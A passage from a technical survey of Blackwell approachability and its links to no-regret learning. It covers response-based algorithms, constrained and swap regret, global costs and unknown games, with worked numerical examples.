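The cone version matters mainly because it also gives the reverse reduction, from no-regret learning to approachability. Suppose a learner chooses each point xₜ from a convex set K before seeing the linear loss ⟨fₜ, x⟩. Abernethy and colleagues turn this into a game with payoff (⟨fₜ, xₜ⟩, −fₜ), whose target is the polar cone of the lifted K. The average payoff lies in the target exactly when the learner has done at least as well as every fixed x in K. Any approachability algorithm can therefore be used as a no-regret learner, which makes the two problems equivalent.

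This reverse direction gives a practical solver when projecting onto the lifted cone takes little computation. Grand-Clément and Kroer's Conic Blackwell Algorithm+ (2021) solves zero-sum games and other min-max problems by running two such learners against each other. It has no step sizes to tune, and for probability distributions and balls, the projection takes little more than sorting a list or applying a formula. Kwon describes modern variants of regret matching, whose projection is trivial, as the state of the art for computing equilibria of large zero-sum games.

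### Which target sets become easier

The support-function version helps most with sets over which we can optimize linear functions quickly but cannot project quickly, such as the convex hull of a graph's matchings or the set of flows through a network. Each round then takes one run of Edmonds's algorithm for matchings, or one shortest-path computation for flows, instead of a projection.

For hulls of response payoffs, using a learning algorithm doesn't remove the difficulty, because the learner still has to compute one value of the support function in every round. In the processor problem, that computation alone takes about six times as long as the controller has. In the games with many costs for which projection is NP-hard, a fast way to find the farthest point in a given direction would give a fast projection through the Frank–Wolfe method, so no such way exists unless P = NP.

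The proof of the bound works for any yₜ in S, not just the farthest point, as long as ⟨wₜ, yₜ⟩ is at least the agent's scalar payoff. For hulls, such a point can be much easier to find.

### Choosing the distance

Euclidean distance is often the wrong measure of success. For example, regret is the largest coordinate of the regret vector, but the Euclidean distance to the negative orthant also depends on every smaller positive coordinate. With K actions, the Euclidean version of the reduction gives regret of order √(TK), although √(T log K) is possible.

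Hart and Mas-Colell's 2001 paper already allowed other directions, replacing the projection direction with the gradient of a potential, a function that is larger farther from the target. If the potential is the sum of the squares of the positive regrets, the result is regret matching. If it is the sum of their fourth powers, the agent plays each action in proportion to the cube of its positive regret. The agent with average regrets of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 would play the first action 96% of the time, compared with 75% under regret matching.

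In the learning approach, our choice of the set of directions determines how we measure distance to the target. Kwon takes a cone as the target and has the algorithm pick directions from a compact convex set X. Any such X works if its nonnegative multiples fill the polar cone. The algorithm then controls the maximum inner product between the average payoff and a point of X. If X is the part of the polar cone inside the unit ball, this maximum is the Euclidean distance to the target. If the target is the negative orthant, X can instead be the set of probability distributions over the coordinates, and the maximum is the largest coordinate of the average payoff. The algorithm still needs an oracle for the scalar game, but only for directions in X.

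Kwon's learner is follow-the-leader with a penalty, usually negative entropy when the learner chooses probability distributions. If no payoff coordinate exceeds M in absolute value, the largest of the d coordinates of the average payoff is at most 2M√(log d / T) after T rounds. With 1,000 coordinates between −1 and 1, this bound falls to 0.05 after about 11,000 rounds, while the Euclidean bound takes 400,000.

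The worked game fits this form because S has only two inequalities. We give each its own payoff coordinate, equal to the amount by which the payoff violates it:

(1 − q/2 − u, c − 1/2).

A direction is now a pair of weights, α for the reward shortfall and β for the cost overrun. If α ≥ β, always playing risky satisfies the half-space condition. Otherwise, tossing a fair coin does. The learner gives more weight to the larger total, so the agent only has to compare the totals so far. It plays risky if the total shortfall is at least as large as the total overrun, and tosses the coin if not. With these two mixed actions, M is 1/2, so Kwon's bound guarantees that neither the average shortfall nor the average overrun exceeds 0.05 after about 280 rounds.

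In other problems the natural distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and the directions come from a cube. Abernethy and colleagues use this distance for calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, where the forecaster picks one of the probabilities 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. To project onto the cube, the learner cuts off coordinates that are too large. It solves the scalar game by using binary search to find two neighbouring forecasts to mix. Only the coordinates for these two forecasts change in each round, so the computing time per round grows like log m, whereas earlier methods needed time polynomial in m.

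### Too many payoff coordinates

A bound that grows like √(log d) allows d to be enormous, but the learner still has to store d weights. Swap regret compares the agent with every fixed rule that replaces each action with an action, possibly itself. With K actions there are K^K such rules, so d is ten billion when K = 10. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, avoid storing these weights by using the fact that every payoff coordinate is linear in the products of one entry of the agent's mixed action and one entry of the opponent's loss vector.

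For K = 10 there are 100 such products, and their averages determine all ten billion coordinates. Dann and colleagues therefore approach a target in this smaller space. Coordinate i of the original vector is the inner product of a fixed vector vᵢ with the vector of products. The largest average coordinate, or 0 if all are negative, is a pseudonorm of the average product vector. Like a norm, it satisfies the triangle inequality and scales with positive multiples. Unlike a norm, it can be zero for a nonzero vector and can differ between x and −x. The learner chooses its directions from the convex hull of the vᵢ.

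With a quadratic penalty, the regret bound does not depend on d, and for swap regret it is of order K√T. A penalty based on maximum entropy recovers the better bound, √(TK log K), and for swap regret this penalty has a formula that is quick to compute.

The quadratic version runs in polynomial time per round under three assumptions. First, the agent's action set has a separation oracle. Second, the opponent's losses are nonnegative and include a positive multiple of each unit vector. Third, we have a regret oracle, which computes the largest coordinate of any weighted sum of payoffs. This is easy for swap regret, because we can find the best replacement for each action separately. But if we described a hull of response payoffs by all its supporting half-spaces, the regret oracle would have to find the most violated one, which amounts to the original difficulty of computing the distance to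 the hull.

### When the reduction loses the best rate

In the worked game, the rule that compares the two totals performs far better than its regret bound guarantees. In expected payoffs, a round of risky play either leaves the total shortfall unchanged or lowers it by 1/2, and a coin toss never raises the total overrun. The sum of the two totals never rises above its starting value of 0. Each total can therefore grow only when it is at most 0, and then by at most 1/2. After T rounds neither average exceeds 1/(2T), so ten rounds are enough to keep both averages at or below 0.05.

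This does not follow from the learner's regret bound, because the bound also covers payoff sequences that the agent never produces. For example, if the opponent always played 2 and a coin decided in each round whether the agent played safe or risky, the two coordinates would move randomly in opposite directions. No learner can avoid a regret of order √T against such a sequence, but this agent does not produce one because it never plays safe with certainty.

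Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large. Their example is an ordinary regret problem with one extra action that makes every payoff coordinate zero. An agent that always plays this action has an average payoff in the target set from the first round. The reduction still produces a learning problem that includes choosing among the original actions, where regret of order √T is unavoidable. A small change to the example removes the perfect action while keeping the gap arbitrarily large.

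Dann and colleagues also give an exact reduction. They combine the learner's direction and the agent's mixed action into a single decision, and compare it with transformed versions of itself. They call the resulting measure improper φ-regret, where φ is the transformation, because φ may map a decision outside the permitted set. This regret equals the approachability error, and the best possible rates are the same. The resulting learning problem is less familiar. Linear transformations cannot turn some improper problems into ordinary regret problems, or even into φ-regret problems whose transformations stay within the permitted set. A lower bound on the learner's regret in the usual reduction is therefore not evidence that the approachability error must shrink slowly.

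### Gradient equilibrium

Another goal for a learner is gradient equilibrium, which requires the average of the gradients at its decisions to converge to zero. It applies to tasks such as correcting the bias of a quantile forecast, where there is no natural fixed decision to compare with. Neither low regret nor gradient equilibrium implies the other. Lee and colleagues nevertheless prove that an algorithm for either gradient equilibrium or approachability can solve the other, so the two are equivalent as algorithmic problems.

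In the algorithm that steers by ȳ, the gradient of the loss fₜ at wₜ is yₜ − rₜ, so if the average gradient converges to zero, the average payoff converges to a point of S. Unconstrained gradient descent with any constant step size makes the average gradient converge to zero under a condition called restorativity. This condition requires that, beyond some radius h, a step against the gradient does not lead farther from the origin, up to an error of second order in the step size. The half-space condition guarantees restorativity here with h = 0.

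Lee and colleagues' general reduction handles cones directly and other sets by lifting. It assumes an oracle for the scalar game and a gradient equilibrium algorithm that supplies the directions. The resulting regret algorithms don't require the number of rounds or a bound on the losses as inputs.

In the reverse reduction, the payoff is the negative gradient, the target is the single point 0, and the agent satisfies the half-space condition by playing a large enough multiple of the direction. This is the problem with the unknown threshold h, for which Lee and colleagues needed an algorithm that tolerates occasional failures. Doubling the size of the decisions each round, instead of growing it linearly in t, reduces the number of failures from about h to about log₂ h. For h = 1,000, that is about 10 failures instead of 1,000. The reverse reduction also preserves bounds that improve when gradients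 are predictable, or that hold over every interval of rounds.

Both reductions preserve the oracle's error rate up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the result of Dann and colleagues, which concerns the best rate for one particular game. A reduction can preserve a guarantee that covers all games of a certain size even if some of those games allow a faster rate.

### Several targets at once

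Sometimes the same actions must steer several average payoffs, each into its own set. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, need this for forecasts that must be calibrated and also pass a second family of statistical tests. Sets that are approachable individually may not be approachable together. In their example, the agent divides a probability of 1 between two actions, and each target requires a different action's probability to be zero on average. Either target is trivial to reach alone, but the two averages always add up to 1, so the agent cannot reach both.

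Hu and colleagues therefore assume a stronger oracle. It takes one direction for each set and a weight for each direction, and returns one action that satisfies the weighted average of the half-space conditions, whatever the opponent plays. A separate learner chooses the directions for each set, and another learner shifts weight towards the sets whose conditions the payoffs have violated most. If L bounds the scalar payoffs, combining m sets adds at most L√(2 log m / T) to the error. For a hundred sets, that is about 3L/√T.

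*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers several agents who must approach one set together but cannot coordinate through shared random draws. A joint version of the half-space condition still characterizes which compact convex sets the agents can approach, but the joint version of the response condition does not.

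## Playing responses to a fictitious opponent instead of projecting

An agent can set its direction using a running average of the farthest points of S, but the proof also works with any points of S that the agent's payoff is sure to match or beat in the current direction. Bernstein and Shimkin's 2015 algorithm gets such points from the response map p*(q). In each round, the agent solves the scalar game for itself and for a fictitious opponent, then computes its response to that opponent's mixed action. The payoff of this response against that action lies in S by definition, so the agent never has to search S.

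### The algorithm

The agent tracks the average payoff r̄ₙ and the average target r̄*ₙ. In the first round it plays any action, picks any q, and stores r(p*(q), q) as the first target point. Every later round has five steps.

1. Compute the gap λ = r̄* − r̄, which runs from the average payoff to the average target.
2. Solve the scalar game for λ, in which the agent maximizes ⟨λ, r(p, q)⟩ and the fictitious opponent minimizes it. The solution is a pair of mixed actions, p for the agent and q* for the fictitious opponent.
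3. Draw an action from p, play it, and observe the real opponent's action b.
4. Compute the response p*(q*) and add the target point r* = r(p*(q*), q*) to the average target.
5. Add r(p, b) to the average payoff.

The agent plays p and uses the response p*(q*) only to compute the next target point. Since S is convex and contains every target point, it also contains their average. The average payoff therefore approaches S if its distance from the average target point shrinks to zero.

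Blackwell's algorithm solves the same kind of scalar game, and the dual of its linear program already gives q*. The only new computation is the response, which replaces the projection. In the processor problem, each round requires two small linear programs. Each takes a tenth of a millisecond, so together they use about one eightieth of the controller's 16 milliseconds. Computing a single value of the support function took about a tenth of a second.

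### One round from the same state

Take the safe-or-risky game after the same 200 rounds as before, with an average payoff of (0.605, 0.54, 0.78). Suppose the average target is (0.625, 0.50, 0.80), which happens to be the payoff of the response to q = 0.8. The gap is then (0.02, −0.04, 0.02), and the scalar game is symmetric:

| Scalar payoff | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.02 |
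| Risky | 0.02 | 0 |

The agent plays risky with probability 1/2, and the opponent plays 2 with probability q* = 1/2. The value of the game is 0.01. Against this opponent, the agent can play risky in every round and stay within the budget, so the response is to play risky with probability 1. The new target point is (1, 0.5, 0.5).

The length of the gap was 0.04899 before the round. It falls to 0.04894 if the real opponent played 1 and to 0.04887 if it played 2. In the next round, the agent plays risky with probability 0.6 after a 1, because the cost has come down a little, and with probability 0.44 after a 2.

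### Why the gap shrinks

Write λₙ for the gap after n rounds, rₙ for the expected payoff in round n and r*ₙ for the target point. Then

nλₙ = (n − 1)λₙ₋₁ + (r*ₙ − rₙ),

and squaring the lengths gives

n²|λₙ|² = (n − 1)²|λₙ₋₁|² + |r*ₙ − rₙ|² + 2(n − 1)⟨λₙ₋₁, r*ₙ − rₙ⟩.

Both r*ₙ and rₙ are expected payoffs of the game, so the distance between them is at most the payoff span ρ. The last term is never positive, for the following reason. With λ = λₙ₋₁,

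⟨λ, rₙ⟩ ≥ max over p of min over q of ⟨λ, r(p, q)⟩
= min over q of max over p of ⟨λ, r(p, q)⟩
= max over p of ⟨λ, r(p, q*)⟩
≥ ⟨λ, r*ₙ⟩.

The first line holds because the agent plays an optimal mixed action, whatever the real opponent does. The second line is the minimax theorem. The third holds because q* is optimal for the fictitious opponent, and the last because the response is one of the mixed actions over which we take the maximum. So n²|λₙ|² grows by at most ρ² per round, and

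d(r̄ₙ, S) ≤ |λₙ| ≤ ρ/√n.

This is Blackwell's bound with the same constant. Unlike Blackwell's proof, this one uses S only at the end, to conclude that the average target lies in it. The average payoff would track the average target even if the agent chose p*(q*) arbitrarily. The agent can also measure the gap between the two averages without knowing the nearest point in S, and that gap is an upper bound on the average payoff's distance to S.

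Solvers usually return approximate solutions. If the two players' mixed actions fall short of optimal by a total of ε, the inner product in the last term can be as large as ε, and adding up the rounds gives |λₙ|² ≤ ρ²/n + ε. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, derive a bound of this kind and then simplify it to a 1/√n term plus ε. That simplification is not valid in general, because taking the square root turns ε into √ε, which is larger than ε when ε is below 1. With ε = 0.001, the bound on |λₙ| never falls below about 0.03. The agent can fix this by scaling λ to length 1 before calling the solver, since the same tolerance then gives a bound of ρ/√n + ε, which approaches 0.001 as n grows.

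### Two valid actions for one state

From the same average payoff, the projection method played risky with probability 0.05 instead of 1/2. Its direction, (0.004, −0.04, 0.002), is almost entirely along the cost coordinate, because the nearest point of S has nearly the same reward as the average payoff. The average target has a noticeably higher reward, so the gap between it and the average payoff weights reward half as much as cost, which makes playing risky more attractive.

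Each action is valid for its own direction. The projection method controls the distance to the nearest point of S, while the response method controls the gap, which is never smaller than that distance. Here the distance was 0.040 and the gap was 0.049. Blackwell's half-space condition allowed every p up to 0.5 in this round, so p = 1/2 satisfies it too, and the distance to S also shrinks.

That doesn't always happen. Suppose the average payoff had been (0.62, 0.51, 0.78) and the average target (0.70, 0.50, 0.80). The gap, (0.08, −0.01, 0.02), is mostly in reward, and the agent plays risky with probability 1. If the opponent plays 2, the distance to S grows from 0.010 to 0.012, while the length of the gap shrinks from 0.0831 to 0.0824. The gap is the quantity to monitor, because a test that checks whether the distance behaves as it does under Blackwell's algorithm would report an error here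 even though the code is correct.

Anagnostides and colleagues describe the difference in terms of separating hyperplanes. Blackwell's touches S, while the response method's lies at the value of the scalar game and may cut through S. In the round we worked through, the smallest inner product of the gap with any point of S that an average payoff can reach is 0.005, at (3/4, 1/2, 1/2), while the value of the game is 0.01. If the agent stored that extreme point as its target, it could play risky with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. With the response payoff as its target, it must play risky with probability 1/2. The response payoff leaves the agent less freedom, but the agent can compute it without knowing the shape of S.

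### A game whose target is the origin

Bernstein and Shimkin explain the algorithm by means of an auxiliary game. In this game the agent picks both p and q*, and an auxiliary opponent picks both p* and q. The payoff is the difference

r(p*, q*) − r(p, q),

and the agent wants its average to approach the origin. If the agent knew p* and q, it could copy them by setting p = p* and q* = q. The two terms would then be equal and the payoff zero. The dual condition therefore holds, and the origin is approachable.

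The response method is Blackwell's algorithm applied to the auxiliary game. The target there is a single point, so the projection is always that point and requires no computation. The direction is the negative of the auxiliary game's average payoff, and solving for p and q* leads to the scalar game in step 2.

In the real problem, the agent finds q* and then computes p* from the response map, instead of an auxiliary opponent choosing p*. The guarantee from the auxiliary game still applies because it holds for every sequence of p*. Other approachability algorithms would also work in the auxiliary game, so an agent could combine responses with the learned directions of the previous section. This could be used, for example, to measure the gap by its largest coordinate.

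### Variants for three practical problems

When the average payoff is already in S, Blackwell's agent may play anything, but the basic algorithm still plays the scalar game. If an agent using the response method ignored that game for a while, the average payoff and the average target could move apart, and the gap between them would no longer shrink at the proven rate. Bernstein and Shimkin avoid this by setting the average target equal to the average payoff whenever the average payoff is in S, which resets the gap to zero.

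The proof, which their 2013 preprint gives in full, looks back to the last reset, in round m. The average payoff after n rounds is a weighted average of r̄ₘ, which lies in S, and the mean payoff since then. Distance to a convex set is a convex function, so

d(r̄ₙ, S) ≤ ((n − m)/n) · |mean payoff since m − mean target since m|,

and the right-hand side is exactly the length of the modified gap. The bound ρ/√n still holds.

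For a complicated hull, testing whether the average payoff lies in S can be as hard as the projection the agent wants to avoid. But the proof doesn't require the agent to reset every time the average payoff is in S. In a constrained regret problem, the agent can compute the benchmark u*(q̄) with one linear program and reset only when its average reward is at least u*(q̄) and its average cost is permitted. This test misses some points of S because the hull lies below u*, but it never accepts a point outside S.

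The basic algorithm can also lower a reward that is already above the average target, because it brings the average payoff and the average target together. This is a problem when S is unbounded in some direction, as it is for reward. Suppose the average payoff is (0.68, 0.52, 0.77) and the average target is (0.625, 0.50, 0.80). The gap is (−0.055, −0.02, 0.03), and the solution to the scalar game is to play safe, partly because that brings the reward down. Bernstein and Shimkin therefore set the reward component of the gap to zero whenever the average reward is above its target, and each cost component to zero whenever that average cost is below its target. Here the direction becomes (0, −0.02, 0.03). Every mixed action now solves the scalar game, so the agent can keep playing risky.

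The general version uses the cone of all directions in which one can move from every point of S without leaving S. The gap then only has to approach the set of vectors opposite to these directions, rather than the origin. This requires a projection again, but the cone is usually an orthant, so projecting means setting some coordinates to zero. The bound stays the same.

The third variant is for agents that don't see the opponent's actions, so it chooses its actions using realized payoffs. The probability that the gap ever reaches ε again after round n is at most 2ρ²/(nε²). For the worked game, Blackwell's algorithm has the same bound.

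### Constrained regret

The method suits constrained regret because the benchmark's definition already specifies the response. The response to q* is any permitted mixed action that attains u*(q*), which the agent finds by solving a single convex or linear program. The target point consists of the resulting reward, the resulting cost and q*. The agent's average reward is asymptotically at least the value of the lower convex hull of u* at q̄, and its average cost converges to Γ, although the agent never computes the hull.

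Since the opponent's frequencies are part of the payoff vector, the average of the fictitious q* converges to the real q̄, but the individual q* can lie anywhere. In the worked game, if they are all close to 1/2, the target rewards are close to 1. If half are 0 and half are 1, the target rewards average 3/4, which is the hull's value at 1/2. The proof doesn't rule out the second case, so the guarantee is only for the hull.

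One application is merging several yes-or-no classifiers into a single decision. Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin had treated this as a constrained regret problem in 2010. The reward is the rate of correct positive decisions, and the constraint limits the rate of false alarms.

### Reward per unit of cost

Sometimes the agent wants the highest ratio of total reward to total cost, where every cost is positive. If cost is time, this is reward per hour. The best ratio in hindsight is

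R*(q) = maxₐ u(a, q)/c(a, q).

Some single action attains the maximum ratio, because a mixture's ratio always lies between the lowest and highest ratios of its actions. The agent therefore computes its response by comparing one ratio per action.

Suppose a long job takes four hours and always pays 4. A short job takes one hour and pays 3 if the opponent plays action 1, but nothing if it plays action 2. If the opponent plays action 2 with frequency q, the long job earns 1 per hour and the short job earns 3(1 − q) per hour, so the short job is better when q < 2/3.

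The general rule about convex hulls gives nothing useful here. Its goal for q is the set of all pairs (u, c) whose ratio is at least R*(q), including pairs with costs that no job has. Putting a very small weight on a pair like (1,000, 1,000), which meets the goal at q = 1, brings the ratio of a weighted average down to nearly 1. The closed convex hull therefore guarantees only a ratio of 1 at every q, which the agent could get by always taking the long job.

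The response method can do better because its target points are payoffs of actual responses. Bernstein and Shimkin define a relaxed benchmark R₁(q) as follows. Write q as the average of finitely many mixed actions q₁, q₂ and so on, and let aⱼ be the action with the best ratio against qⱼ. Then R₁(q) is the lowest possible value of

Σⱼ u(aⱼ, qⱼ) / Σⱼ c(aⱼ, qⱼ).

In the limit, the ratio of average reward to average cost is provably at least R₁(q̄). The average payoff converges to the average target, and costs stay away from zero, so the two reward-to-cost ratios converge to each other. The ratio for the average target is one of the values in the definition of R₁ at the average of the fictitious q*. This average converges to q̄ and R₁ is continuous, which gives the bound at q̄.

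In the job example, R₁(q) = (3 + 1.5q)/(1 + 4.5q) up to q = 2/3, and 1 after that.

| q | Best ratio R*(q) | Relaxed benchmark R₁(q) | Ratio the agent can always secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 1/2, the worst division has q = 0 in a quarter of the rounds and q = 2/3 in the others. The agent takes short jobs in the q = 0 rounds and long jobs in the others, and averages earnings of 3.75 and 3.25 hours of work per round. The long jobs have more weight because they take up most of the time.

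This pattern is general. R₁ never falls below the ratio the agent can secure against every opponent, and it lies strictly above that ratio wherever R* does. R₁ equals R* when the opponent always plays the same action. Mannor and Shimkin obtained a similar guarantee in 2008 by responding to calibrated forecasts, which take much more computation.

### Global costs

A global cost is a function G of the average payoff vector that isn't just a sum over rounds. A standard example is load balancing with two machines. Type 1 jobs take one hour on machine A and two hours on machine B, and type 2 jobs take the reverse. The agent has to assign each job before learning its type, and G is the larger of the two average loads.

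If the agent uses machine A with probability p and type 2 has frequency q, the loads are p(1 + q) and (1 − p)(2 − q). The response makes them equal:

p*(q) = (2 − q)/3, which gives G*(q) = (1 + q)(2 − q)/3.

In general, the response to q is any p that minimizes G(r(p, q)), and the minimum value is G*(q), the best cost in hindsight. If G is convex, finding a response means solving a convex program.

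When G is convex and G* is concave, the set of pairs that satisfy G ≤ G* is convex, so no relaxation is needed and the agent's cost ends up at or below G*(q̄). This applies to the two machines, where G* is at most 3/4, whereas an agent that assigns jobs with a fixed probability can guarantee only a load of 1, by tossing a fair coin. Even-Dar and colleagues, who introduced global costs in 2009, used Blackwell's algorithm, with its projections, for problems of this kind. For costs that are norms of the load vector, Kwon later proved an explicit bound on the average regret that falls like 1/√T.

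If G is convex but G* isn't concave, Bernstein and Shimkin prove a guarantee only for the upper concave hull of G*, the smallest concave function above it. This guarantee is still never worse than what a fixed mixed action can secure. If G isn't convex either, the guarantee applies to the lower convex hull of G.

The concave hull can be much too easy a target. In an example from Mannor and colleagues' work on unknown games, the agent has two costs and wants to keep the larger of their averages small.

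| Costs | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First action | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Second action | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |

Against an opponent who always plays the same action, the lowest possible loss is 4, so the concave hull is 4 for every q. If the opponent plays both actions equally often, an agent that always takes its first action has a loss of only 3.5 in each component. Always taking the second action would reduce this to 2.5, but it gives a loss of 5 against an opponent who never switches. No strategy can achieve the lowest loss in both cases. To keep its loss near 4 while the opponent plays only action 1, the agent has to take its first action almost every time. If the opponent then plays action 2 for equally many rounds, the agent's loss ends up at about 3.5 or more.

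Mannor and colleagues therefore propose a sharper benchmark. For each way of dividing the opponent's play into parts, they average the payoffs of the responses to those parts and apply G to the average. The benchmark is the highest resulting cost. For convex G, the benchmark never exceeds the concave hull, because the cost of an average is at most the average of the costs. In the example, the benchmark is 3.5 at equal frequencies.

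They doubt that Bernstein and Shimkin's method can reach this benchmark, since nothing controls where the fictitious q* lie. But the benchmark takes the worst case over all divisions, including the agent's own sequence of q*. The argument for R₁ therefore carries over whenever the benchmark is continuous, and in this example the response method also guarantees 3.5. For constrained regret with a single reward in a known game, the sharper benchmark is the same as the hull, so it gives no improvement.

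### What the method needs

The agent must be able to compute a response to every q, not only to those the real opponent is likely to play. A response map can be hard to find for a set specified geometrically, such as a ball in payoff space. But for a convex set with an explicit description, the agent can compute a response to q by solving a convex program for the mixed action whose payoff is nearest to the set.

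That choice also works when S isn't approachable. The target points then lie within α of S, where α is the largest distance from S at which an opponent's mixed action can keep the agent's best response. The agent ends up within α of S without computing α. For the target we rejected earlier, a reward of 3/4 at a cost of 1/2, α is about 0.18, and an opponent who always plays 2 can keep the average that far from S. As Mannor and colleagues point out, this doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of deciding approachability, because the agent never learns whether α is zero.

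The agent also has to solve a game in every round, so it must know the payoff table. Bernstein and Shimkin note that the method also works with convex action sets if the payoff is linear in each player's action, and Anagnostides and colleagues use this version for swap regret. With large action sets, solving the scalar game can become the largest part of the computation. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest solving it approximately by running two no-regret learners against each other. They also note that the game changes only slightly between rounds, which a solver might exploit.

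### When the agent does not know the game

Mannor and colleagues remove the need for a payoff table. In each round of their setting, the opponent chooses a list with one payoff vector for each of the agent's actions. The agent doesn't know which lists are possible, and it sees the full list only after it moves. (If it sees only the payoff of the action it played, it can estimate the others by occasionally playing at random.) A response is now a mixed action computed from such a list.

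When the game is unknown, the agent cannot solve for a fictitious opponent, so it responds to the recent past instead. The method divides time into successive blocks of 1, 2, 3, ... rounds.

1. At the start of a block, compute the difference between the total target and the total payoff so far.
2. During the block, keep this direction fixed and run a no-regret algorithm on the scalar payoffs that it produces.
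3. At the end of the block, average the lists of payoffs seen in it and compute the response to this average list.
4. Add the payoff of that response against the average list to the total target, once for each round of the block.

The no-regret algorithm replaces the minimax theorem in the proof. By the end of the block, the agent has done nearly as well in the chosen direction as any fixed mixed action would have, including the response it computes only afterwards. So the inner product, which was never positive in Bernstein and Shimkin's proof, is now at most the regret of the block.

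A longer block gives the no-regret algorithm more time to learn, and its regret per round over L rounds is of order 1/√L. But the direction also becomes more outdated, which adds an error of order √(L/T) over T rounds. The two terms are equal when L is about √T, and both are then of order T^(−1/4). If T is not known in advance, blocks of increasing length achieve the same rate.

The agent cannot avoid blocks by responding to each round separately. Suppose there are two actions, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether each one's reward is 0 or 1. The larger reward averages 3/4, but an agent that must choose before the flips can expect no more than 1/2. Mannor and colleagues also show that no strategy can match this kind of block-by-block comparison at a rate faster than T^(−1/4). A strategy exists that approaches their target set at the rate 1/√T, but the proof doesn't construct it,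 and running it might take an enormous amount of computation.

| Method | Needs the payoff table | Main computations in 10,000 rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Yes | Up to 10,000 projections and 10,000 scalar games | n^(−1/2) |
| Bernstein and Shimkin | Yes | 10,000 responses and 10,000 scalar games | n^(−1/2) |
| Mannor and colleagues | No | About 140 responses | n^(−1/4) |

At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. In the safe-or-risky game, the bound in Mannor and colleagues' proof guarantees an error of 0.05 only after about 3 billion rounds, compared with 1,200 for the other two methods. The bound's constants are loose, so an agent will usually do much better. Still, an agent that knows the game has little reason to accept the slower guarantee. An agent that knows the set of possible lists, though not a payoff table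 in the usual sense, can also keep the faster rate by running a generalized version of Bernstein and Shimkin's algorithm.

Bernstein and Shimkin trace the idea of combining responses with a no-regret learner to Bernstein's 2013 doctoral thesis. The algorithm in the thesis also had an error of order n^(−1/4), but it could adapt to opponents who don't use their full freedom. Their 2015 algorithm reaches the faster rate by solving for the fictitious opponent in every round, but it cannot adapt in this way.

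## A test case: linear swap regret over a convex set

We can compare the methods fairly on linear swap regret because researchers have proved bounds for several algorithms on this problem. The direct approach is provably intractable, but responses are easy to compute, and the published regret bounds differ by large powers of the dimension.

In each round, the agent picks a point p from a convex set P in d dimensions, the opponent picks a loss vector ℓ, and the agent loses ⟨ℓ, p⟩, which we scale to lie between −1 and 1. If P is the set of probability distributions over d actions, p is a mixed action. In other games, P may describe routes through a network or betting strategies in poker. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best fixed point of P. Linear swap regret compares it with every affine map φ(p) = Mp + a that takes P into itself, applied to the agent's own past play:

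linear swap regret = Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, pₜ⟩ − min over φ of Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, φ(pₜ)⟩.

Constant maps are among these self-maps, so linear swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, and it can be much larger. Suppose P is the square of points (x, y) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The agent alternates between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the opponent sets the loss to −y when x is 1 and to +y when x is −1. The agent's total loss is zero. Any constant choice would also have a total loss of zero, because its losses cancel, so the ordinary regret is zero. But the agent's x predicts the loss on y, so replacing each (x, y) with (x, x) would have given a loss of −1 in every round. The linear swap regret is therefore 1 per round.

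The constant part a matters too, because every map of the form Mp fixes the origin. Without a, an agent whose set contains the origin could play the origin forever and have no regret.

### Equilibrium and manipulation

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player their own part, and no player can gain by applying a fixed rule to their recommendations. A linear correlated equilibrium requires this only for rules that are affine self-maps. If every player's linear swap regret per round falls to zero, the joint record of play approaches the set of linear correlated equilibria. When each player's convex set is the set of probability distributions over their actions, linear correlated equilibria are the ordinary correlated equilibria, and linear swap regret is the same as swap regret.

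For other sets, even defining swap regret is difficult. The centre of the square is the midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but also of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A rule that replaces corners with other corners can send these two pairs to pairs with different midpoints. Affine maps avoid the ambiguity because they act on the centre directly.

The other reason to want low swap regret is protection against an opponent who knows the agent's algorithm. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 auction result in which a seller takes the entire surplus from bidders who run standard no-regret algorithms. An agent is non-manipulable if no opponent can earn noticeably more per round than by committing to one mixed action and letting the agent respond optimally. Low linear swap regret is necessary for non-manipulability, according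 to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), but nobody has shown it to be sufficient.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the exact condition, which is low profile swap regret. To define it, we multiply each coordinate of pₜ by each coordinate of ℓₜ and average each product over the rounds. We then write the resulting matrix of averages as a weighted average of the product matrices of some other pairs (p, ℓ). The regret of a pair is the loss of p against ℓ minus the smallest possible loss against ℓ. Profile swap regret per round is the lowest weighted average of these regrets over all ways of choosing the pairs and their weights. Computing it from a record of play is NP-hard, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the total over T rounds of order √T.

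### Searching the self-maps

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks published the classical reduction from linear swap regret to ordinary regret in 2008. Each round has three steps.

1. A learner picks a self-map φₜ.
2. The agent finds a fixed point of the map, a point pₜ with φₜ(pₜ) = pₜ, and plays it. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists.
3. The opponent picks ℓₜ, and the learner receives the loss ⟨ℓₜ, φ(pₜ)⟩ for each self-map φ.

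Because pₜ is a fixed point, the agent's loss equals the learner's loss, so the agent's linear swap regret is the learner's ordinary regret over the set of self-maps. An affine map has d(d + 1) entries, and a good learner's regret in n dimensions grows like √(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This gives linear swap regret of order d√T, up to those factors.

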